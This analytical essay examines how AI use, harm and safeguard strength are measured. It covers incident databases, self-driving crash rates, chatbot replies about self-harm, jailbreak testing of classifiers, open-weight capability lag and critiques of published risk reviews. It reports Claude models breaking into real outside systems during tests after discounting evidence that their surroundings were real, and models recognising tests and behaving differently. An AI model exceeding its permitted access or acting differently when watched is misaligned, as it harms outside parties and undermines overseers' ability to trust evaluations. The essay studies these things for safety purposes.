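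This calculation assumes that revenue comes from selling use. Subscriptions weaken that assumption, since a subscriber who doubles their use pays no more. The calculation also requires the average price customers paid, after discounts and changes in the models they chose. Their choice of settings can change that price too. Turning off a faster processing mode would have cut Steinberger's bill from $1.3 million to about $300,000, so a company could more than quadruple its revenue from a similar customer who turned that mode on, without selling any more tokens. OpenAI covered Steinberger's bill, so those 603 billion tokens brought in no revenue from a customer.

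The price of a fixed level of performance is the wrong price to use here. If that price fell tenfold, the formula would give a 120-fold rise in Anthropic's volume, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grew about fourfold a year, and that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures suggest that Anthropic's capacity grew roughly sevenfold, before allowing for cheaper chips, smaller models or a larger share of computing going to customers. A rise in volume of around tenfold fits them much better than a 120-fold rise.

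The formula can also reveal inconsistent figures. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that OpenRouter's tokens nearly tripled after March 2026 while its revenue per token fell by about 60%. These changes imply that revenue rose by only about a fifth. But Asplund also reports that revenue grew 29% a month over four months, which would make it 2.8 times as large. Either the figures cover different periods or kinds of revenue, or at least one of them is wrong.

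## Counting harm and dividing it by use

Harm is even harder to count than use. Most of it never reaches a public record, and which harms are recorded depends on who was looking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025 in the best-known AI incident database. The rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists took more interest in its failures, and the count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

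### Where the counts come from

| Source | How a harm gets into it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit news stories and other reports, and editors review them | Harm that nobody publicised, especially outside English-language media |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software collects news in many languages, and language models sort it | Harm outside the news |
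| Mandatory crash reports | Companies must tell a regulator about certain crashes | Every other kind of AI harm |
| Company prevalence figures | A company measures how often something happens on its own service | Rival services, and anything the company keeps private |
| Surveys | Researchers question a sample of people | Harm that people don't notice, remember or admit to |

The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors send in stories they happen to come across, so the incident count depends partly on what they read.

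The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, which at the time contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident). Its software groups articles published within four days of each other, so new coverage of the same event a week later can be counted as a second incident. The collection also includes articles about general trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, they found 77 matches for 2025. Three separate cases remained after they removed the duplicates and trend pieces.

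Companies have data on things that no journalist could count. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. This figure measures exposure, because it counts people who raised the subject, regardless of how ChatGPT replied.

Surveys can capture harms that the news doesn't cover because they are too private or too common. They can also measure exposure. In a spring 2025 survey, 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support.

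### Why recorded incidents rise

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

Recorded harm grew 1.55-fold between 2024 and 2025. If the share of harm that gets recorded stayed the same, the harm rate roughly halved if use tripled, but rose by 29% if use grew by only a fifth. If the recorded share instead grew 1.55-fold, total harm didn't change.

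A change of that size in the recorded share is quite possible. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If half the cases reaching each stage passed it, 1 in 64 would enter the database. Raising the pass rate at one stage from a half to three quarters would increase the count by 50%, almost as much as it actually rose.

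Some harms are far more likely than others to become public. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American customer can go viral within hours. But if a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, they may never learn that a model was involved.

Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The count also depends on how hard the editors search. A roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) describes concentrated searches of news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents that contributors had missed. Such searches make the database more complete, but they raise the count even if incidents have not become more common. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals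 for past years keep changing. A fair comparison would count each year's incidents after the same delay, say twelve months after the year ended.

At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) presented a more reassuring result. The number of incidents in its monitor was rising, but the rate was stable. On its website, the OECD goes further, saying that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news".

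Both rates divide incidents by the number of AI-related news events rather than by use, so they don't show whether harm per use has changed. If newspapers run more stories about AI companies' share prices, the incident rate falls, though nobody is any safer. The rates do show whether AI's failures are taking up a larger share of AI coverage. Apparently they aren't, so growing media interest in AI could explain much of the rise in the monitor's count.

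Shares of coverage can also mislead because a theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Suppose cyberattacks made up 30 of 100 incidents one year and 45 of 200 the next. Their share would have fallen from 30% to 22.5% while their number rose by half.

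### News reports against crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check news reports against a fuller record. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on news reports. The database performed poorly, and this finding is more convincing because Sean McGregor, a co-author of the paper, helped create the database.

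The database contained between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, which means that one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. News often arrives late, so the team also tried shifting the series by up to six months in either direction. The best match, with the news two months behind, had a correlation of 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

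Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", meaning persistent but under control. The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would give 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

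kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 months and those months were therefore assigned to a "no evidenced occurrence" phase that the collision record never entered. In the other 39 months, the two records gave the same phase 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance. This agreement is a little better than the kappa suggests, but still far too weak for a regulator to use to determine what phase a harm is in.

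The paper gives the period of overlap as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The percentages match 85 months, so the starting date may be wrong. The main result holds either way, because a correlation of 0.123 would not be significant with 74 or 85 months.

The two records moved in opposite directions after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while the AI Incident Database showed a slight rise in incidents because the suspension attracted so much coverage. An investigator relying only on the news might have concluded that the suspension had failed, or that the harm had moved to Cruise's competitors.

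Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by California's mileage from December 2020 to November 2024. There were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate drifted downwards, and they suggest that growth in driving, rather than rising danger, explains the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning that if there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. The mileage covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere. Dividing the mandatory collision reports by the same mileage would have been a better test.

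They conclude that experts should interpret incident data because statistical models can't do it alone. To demonstrate this, they read the reports and picked out moments when the risk changed, such as Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. Experts probably can do better than the models, but the demonstration wasn't a blind test because these experts already had the collision record.

### Deepfakes and a doubtful denominator

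Nobody reports total use of deepfakes the way mileage is reported for cars, but people still make strong claims about them. The AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and a headline in *The Guardian* then presented this as the finding of a study.

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated exposure from the number of stars (bookmarks) that eight deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. They adjusted for media attention using Google searches for "deepfake". They found that risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months, and linked the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

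Roop and FaceFusion came too late to have caused the supposed jump. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates Roop's code repository to 28 May 2023, 14 months after the supposed jump, and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023.

The date of the jump is also unstable. If old stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months instead of 24, the jump moves to February 2022. A rerun with the original 24 months puts it in September 2021. When the model allows more frequent changes, the lasting high-risk period starts in January 2023, close to when the raw counts start rising sharply. In every version, deepfake incidents are rare at first and common later, which the raw counts already showed.

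A deeper problem is that the model's measure of risk can miss a steady rise. The model predicts the number of incidents each month from GitHub stars, Google searches and a smooth curve over time. The measured risk is the gap between the actual number and the prediction. The curve absorbs much of the long-term growth in incidents, so if deepfakes became steadily more harmful per use, the measured risk might hardly change.

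This helps explain why the risk score was close to its long-run average from February to September 2025, even though the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Abraham and colleagues say that risk may really have returned to normal, or that the exposure figure may just have grown faster than the incidents. GitHub stars can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because people who make deepfakes on a website or phone app may never use GitHub.

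They also report that a TikTok policy of August 2020 reduced deepfake risk, based on a comparison of the three months before it with the three months after. In those years the database contained 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so three months would usually contain one incident or none. Those are far too few incidents to show whether the policy worked, let alone whether the people it stopped moved to another platform.

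### Four trajectories and a break-even rule

Mengesha and colleagues classify a harm by comparing its exposure and its harm rate across two periods. Their four classes do not include total harm, but in half of the cases its direction follows from the changes in exposure and harm rate.

| Class | Exposure | Harm rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Rises |
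| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Could rise or fall |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Could rise or fall |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Falls |

A fifth label, unclassifiable, covers cases where the evidence can't establish one of the trends.

"Mitigating" is the class to be careful with. A harm whose rate falls by 10% while use triples gets the same label as one whose rate falls by 90%, but the first nearly triples in total and the second shrinks by 70%. The dividing line follows from the definition of total harm:

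change in total harm = change in exposure × change in harm rate

The change in total harm equals the change in use multiplied by the change in the harm rate, where each change is the later value divided by the earlier one. Total harm falls only if this product is below 1, so the harm rate has to fall by a larger factor than use grows. If use triples, the rate must drop below a third of its old level.

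| Growth in use | Cut in the harm rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 33% |
| 2-fold | 50% |
| 3-fold | 67% |
| 7-fold | 86% |
| 10-fold | 90% |

Harm per use also has to keep falling for as long as use keeps growing, or total harm will rise. If use triples every year, a safeguard that removes 90% of harm per use offsets only about two years of growth.

Reported crashes involving self-driving cars in the US rose from 537 to 1,021 in 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell 42%, from 9.4 to about 5.5. Because mileage grew 3.3-fold, the rate would have had to fall 70% to keep the total number of crashes from rising. That total doesn't subtract the crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles.

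The mileage for 2025 is an estimate based on the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, and its share of the industry. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. The second is Waymo's share of crash reports, so using it for mileage assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. The crash rate falls from 2024 with either figure. Using 68% alone gives about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million miles, a fifth lower than in 2024.

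### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied the same method to chatbots, asking how often they encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a count based on company figures runs into the millions.

They built that count in steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the US.
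2. They scaled this up using ChatGPT's share of traffic to chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to get the number of relevant conversations, counting one per user per week.
4. They used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate the share of conversations with an undesired reply. It was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

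| | 2024 | 2025 | Later value ÷ earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The harm rate fell to about 0.56 of its old level. (The paper gives nearly the same number but prints the division upside down, as 3 ÷ 1.7.) Use tripled, so the total would have fallen only if the rate had dropped below 0.33 of its old level. The trajectory is therefore mitigating, even though the number of undesired replies rose by 1.6 million.

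Several of these inputs are uncertain. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it had chosen for being difficult, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. If the rates for both years are too high by the same proportion, the proportional fall is unaffected. The 0.15% comes from a single announcement in October 2025 and is used for both years, so all the estimated growth in exposure comes from growth in users. As a rough check, a survey found that the share of American adults who had used chatbots for health information doubled between 2024 and December 2025. If relevant conversations also doubled, undesired replies rose by about 11% instead of 67%.

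Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation to allow for such errors. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values roughly within those margins. The resulting weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

The published figure of 58.6% is lower than the simulated chance that chatbots became safer per conversation. Under the stated margins, the harm rate fell by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rose by more than 5% in 14%. The published weights are lower because a further adjustment subtracts the 14% from the 82% and treats only the remaining 68% as classifiable. The same margins also imply about an 85% chance that total harm rose, which none of the classes shows.

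The simulation probably exaggerates the uncertainty about the rate because it varies harm and exposure independently, even though Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm from the exposure. If their number of conversations were wrong by half, harm and exposure would both be wrong by half and the rate would stay the same. The rate therefore depends on OpenAI's test results and on whether they hold for other chatbots.

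Comparing whole years also hides a reversal. By December 2025, weekly users had grown about 7-fold since January 2024, while the share of undesired replies had fallen from 60% to 8%. That is just enough to break even:

- January 2024: 34 million × 0.15% × 60% ≈ 31,000 undesired replies a week
- December 2025: 243 million × 0.15% × 8% ≈ 29,000 undesired replies a week

The average for 2024 was 46,000 a week, so the December figure is more than a third lower. On these estimates, total harm was still higher in 2025 than in 2024. Roughly four fifths of the undesired replies in 2025 came before August, when OpenAI released a better model.

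### What ChatGPT's figures could hide

That encouraging result depends on the assumption that every chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT did. Mengesha and colleagues had figures only from OpenAI, so they applied its rates to the whole market. The assumption mattered more as ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%. If people were moving to chatbots with weaker safeguards, this method could not have detected it.

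As an illustration, suppose that the other 40% of conversations in 2025 kept the 2024 rate of 60%, while ChatGPT's averaged 33%. Undesired replies would then be:

12 million × (0.6 × 33.3% + 0.4 × 60%) ≈ 5.3 million

| | Undesired replies in the year | Undesired replies a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.4 million | 46,000 (average) |
| 2025, if all chatbots matched ChatGPT | 4 million | 29,000 (December) |
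| 2025, if the others did not improve | 5.3 million | 105,000 (December) |

These figures are hypothetical. Nobody has shown that other chatbots had a rate of 60% in either year. The 40% share applies only to the end of 2025, so 5.3 million is somewhat too high even under the illustration's assumptions. The harm rate for the year would still have fallen, to 44%, and the class would still be mitigating. But the December total would be more than twice the 2024 average instead of a third below it.

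The two cases show that whether the weekly total rose or fell depends on the missing figures. The total was higher than in 2024 if undesired replies made up more than about 20% of these conversations on other chatbots in December 2025, and lower if they made up less. As of May 2026, Google had not published even the share of Gemini's users who have such conversations.

Even a high rate elsewhere wouldn't prove displacement, since people may have chosen those chatbots for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's safeguards.

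The average could also hide a problem among teenagers, who feature in most of the publicised suicides. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, but is still small compared with ChatGPT. Companion chatbots tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or companion chatbots separately. A serious rise in harm in either group could have little effect on a total that ChatGPT dominates.

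## Testing whether safeguards are getting stronger

Chatbots give bad replies about self-harm often enough for estimates to show an improvement within months, but analysts have no unprecedented catastrophes to count. If the risk of one were 2% a year, the chance of five years passing without one would be 90%. If a new safeguard halved the yearly risk, that chance would be 95%. Five years without a catastrophe therefore can't show whether the safeguard worked.

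The evaluation organisation METR relied partly on a much shorter record, weeks of use without a major incident, when it rated the risk from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible" in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A record that short is good evidence that disasters are not frequent, but it provides almost no evidence against rare ones.

Common failures are a poor guide to rare ones. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke estimated the cost of AI agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the cost, and the costliest 1% for 20%. A safeguard that prevented every mistake in the other 90% of sessions would make failures look rare, but would remove only 43% of the cost. Two statistical curves fit the data, but they predict very different costs for rarer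 failures. In 10,000 times as many sessions, the worst one would typically cost about $10,000 on one curve and $760,000 on the other.

Testers can attack a safeguard to measure how long an expert needs to defeat it, how often attacks succeed over many attempts, and which models and harms it covers. Companies can also measure how many harmless requests their safeguards block, how much the safeguards cost to run, and how long failures go unnoticed.

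### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, looks for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well, and UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

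The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required finding a new one. The comparison therefore leaves out the work of discovering the public one. It still fairly measures what an attacker faced at the time, but if someone published the newer attack and the company had not yet fixed the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes.

Results from two models and one type of harm can't show how fast the whole industry is improving. UK AISI found that protection was very uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The same model was often much easier to misuse outside biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models were particularly hard to protect.

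More capable models weren't reliably better protected. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them. A single company's safeguards have a limited effect, because an attacker who needs seven hours to defeat one model may need ten minutes to defeat an equally useful rival.

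### Repeated attempts

A safeguard that stops most attempts can still offer poor protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% over ten attempts and 99% over a hundred. Closing the account after five attempts would limit that chance to 23%, provided the attacker couldn't open another.

Anthropic guards its models with classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic made a large-scale count of successful attacks. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model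 would give.

| Classifier system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Running cost (previous generation = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: checks prompts and replies separately | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier: reads each reply together with its prompt | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Two-stage system: a cheap classifier passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.3 |

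The fall from 19 to 9 is less certain than it looks because it is based on few discoveries. Even if the exchange classifier and the previous generation were equally strong, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

Different measures of strength can also give different results. The two-stage system did as well as the exchange classifier per query, but attackers found its vulnerabilities sooner, after 33 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between the two tests, which may explain some of the difference.

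The result also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. Outside experts did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final design in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, and it had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of all the systems. That is strong evidence of how well the design resists those attackers, but a state laboratory could spend far longer trying to break it.

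An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards may still receive worse answers. One type of attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference suggests that other attacks could lower answer quality less, so testers should record how good the answers are as well as whether the model complied.

### Cost and false alarms

Classifiers now need much less computing to run. Those in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing than that generation, and the final design used less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. These ratios imply that the overhead rose from 23.7% to about 36%, then fell to about 0.9% a year after the first paper. The estimate is rough because the classifiers guarded different models.

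This fall in overhead is large enough that the total computing spent on classifiers could drop even if use grew rapidly. If use grew tenfold and each use took the same computing as before, cutting overhead from 23.7% to 0.9% would still reduce that total by about 60%.

False alarms seem to have become rarer per conversation, but their total number may not have fallen. The early classifiers raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, while the final design flagged 0.05% of traffic. Per million conversations, that is a fall from 3,800 to 500. If the number of conversations grew tenfold, the total blocked would still rise from 3,800 to 5,000, though some of these would be real attacks. The early figure is imprecise because it rests on only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

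A company can also reduce refusals by sending suspicious requests to a weaker model. According to the newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 redirects cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A harmless user whose request is redirected gets a worse answer, which would not show up in a count of refusals.

### Time to detect and respond

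Determined experts have defeated so many safeguards that how soon a company notices a failure matters too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August. Its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones. Anthropic then ran a broad scan of 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

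A delay of about seven months is long for a company searching its own records. Customers' conversations may be harder to search, and the developer of an open-weight model has no records of private use. Average detection times can also make a company's monitoring look better than it is, because they include only the failures it eventually found. Planting known test cases among ordinary records would show what share of them the monitoring catches, and how quickly.

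### Protected by safeguards or by limited ability

A model may be safe because its safeguards work or because it could not do serious harm even without them. For a single attempt to cause a catastrophe:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model is able × chance that the safeguards fail

Suppose an old model has a 1% chance of being able to help an attacker cause a catastrophe, and its safeguards fail half the time. The chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. A new model has a 50% chance of being able to help, and its safeguards fail only 10% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 5%. The risk is ten times higher even though the safeguards fail one-fifth as often. To separate the effect of capability from the effect of safeguards, testers have to measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, then how much of that an attacker can still obtain with them on.

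Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relied on both kinds of safety when it assessed misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment. It considered the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from severe misalignment that affected all of a model's behaviour and that nobody had detected.

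METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

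If a model is safe only because its abilities are limited, that safety disappears as models improve, and testers may not notice. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

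### When a model recognises a test

Test results can improve without any change in how a model behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is:

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%

If a new version recognises 98% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls to about 0.12%, less than half what it was. But the rate in real use is 1%, the same as before.

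Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may be more common than the company believes. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that planned to underperform. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. The search relied partly on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed a model that left such plans out.

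A bad test result can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes nothing is at stake may behave more recklessly than it would with a customer. In the four break-ins, Anthropic's testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Tests that attack a separate classifier are probably less prone to either error, because the classifier only labels text and doesn't pursue a task.

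### Whether safeguards postpone a larger failure

A safeguard that performs well in every test might still do harm by delaying failure until AI is more powerful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare this to giving chalk to a climber who is certain to fall. The chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls, and an accident that would have broken a few bones kills her instead.

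Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is likely to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safeguards increase the power that AI is likely to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not add safeguards. The argument does not apply to most safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't allow the scalpel to become more dangerous later.

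Suppose AI without safeguards would soon cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, while AI with safeguards would fail years later and kill a million. If failure is certain either way, the safeguards result in 990,000 more deaths. If they also make failure less likely, they reduce expected deaths only when the chance of the later disaster is below 1%, because 1% of a million is 10,000.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. A constant risk of 10% a year makes failure almost inevitable in the long run, but if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the risk can't keep falling towards zero because safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment. They add that destruction doesn't require the precise control that near-perfect safety does, and that even if AI strengthens attack and defence equally, attack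 will at some point be briefly ahead. If the risk never falls below some minimum, failure is certain eventually, but at 0.1% a year it would take 1,000 years on average, and few people would refuse a safeguard because it would fail that far in the future.

A better reply is that the argument covers only the first failure. An injured climber stops climbing, but AI companies would probably continue after an early accident. If the later disaster happened anyway, the world without safeguards would suffer both, and 1,010,000 people would die instead of a million. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is clearly right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger.

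They answer that later AI disasters are not certain, and that an early one might make people more careful. It might, but they also call it "somewhat naive" to expect a severe failure to end AI development for good. A milder failure seems even less likely to do so. The early accident would have to change what companies and governments do enough to offset the deaths it caused.

Other critics accept that failures will happen and aim to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this could contain the worst disasters, but they concede that some measures both help prevent failure and reduce the harm it causes. Monitoring that lets a company detect misuse and withdraw a model quickly does both, whereas training a model to refuse mainly helps prevent failure.

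Delay can also be valuable. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Governments could use that time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or stockpiling vaccines, so that a later failure does less damage than an earlier one would have. If they do not prepare, they will face more powerful AI after the delay with no better defences.

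## Tracking movement between models and systems

A safeguard that only delays harm is worth more the longer the delay lasts. For AI, that depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Risk moves from a closed model to an open-weight one in four steps:

1. A closed model gains a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help.
2. Its developer adds safeguards that stop most people from misusing the ability.
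3. An open-weight model reaches the same ability, and users can remove whatever safeguards it has.
4. Someone whom the closed model blocked turns to the open-weight model.

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Suppose the closed model's safeguards stop 100 attacks a month, and half of the blocked attackers switch to an open-weight model as soon as one is good enough. With a lag of eight months, the safeguards prevent 1,000 attacks in the first year, 800 before the open-weight model arrives and 200 afterwards. With a lag of five months, they prevent 850. If every attacker switches, the totals fall to 800 and 500, so the length of the lag matters more when more attackers are willing to switch.

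### Measuring the lag

Testers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks. They find the first closed model that scored as well as the open-weight one, then subtract its release date from the open-weight model's. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, did this for hacking. It used longer attacks on simulated networks as well as 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. One of the longer attacks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

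| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | Over 7 months |

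UK AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 7-month figure is for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time; V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. The evidence that the lag has narrowed is fairly weak because it comes from a handful of models and the two ranges overlap. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The result applies only to hacking.

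This method can measure the delay only for abilities that open-weight models have already reached. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The July estimate could not show how long open-weight models would take to match them.

Switching can also save an attacker money. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who moved from Opus 4.5 to V4-Pro could therefore run about 45 times as many of these tasks for the same money, so displacement could increase total harm. But these figures use the developers' advertised prices, and tasks that both models always solve are probably easier than average. On harder tasks, a cheap model that fails repeatedly may cost more per success.

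### A steady lag and rising ability

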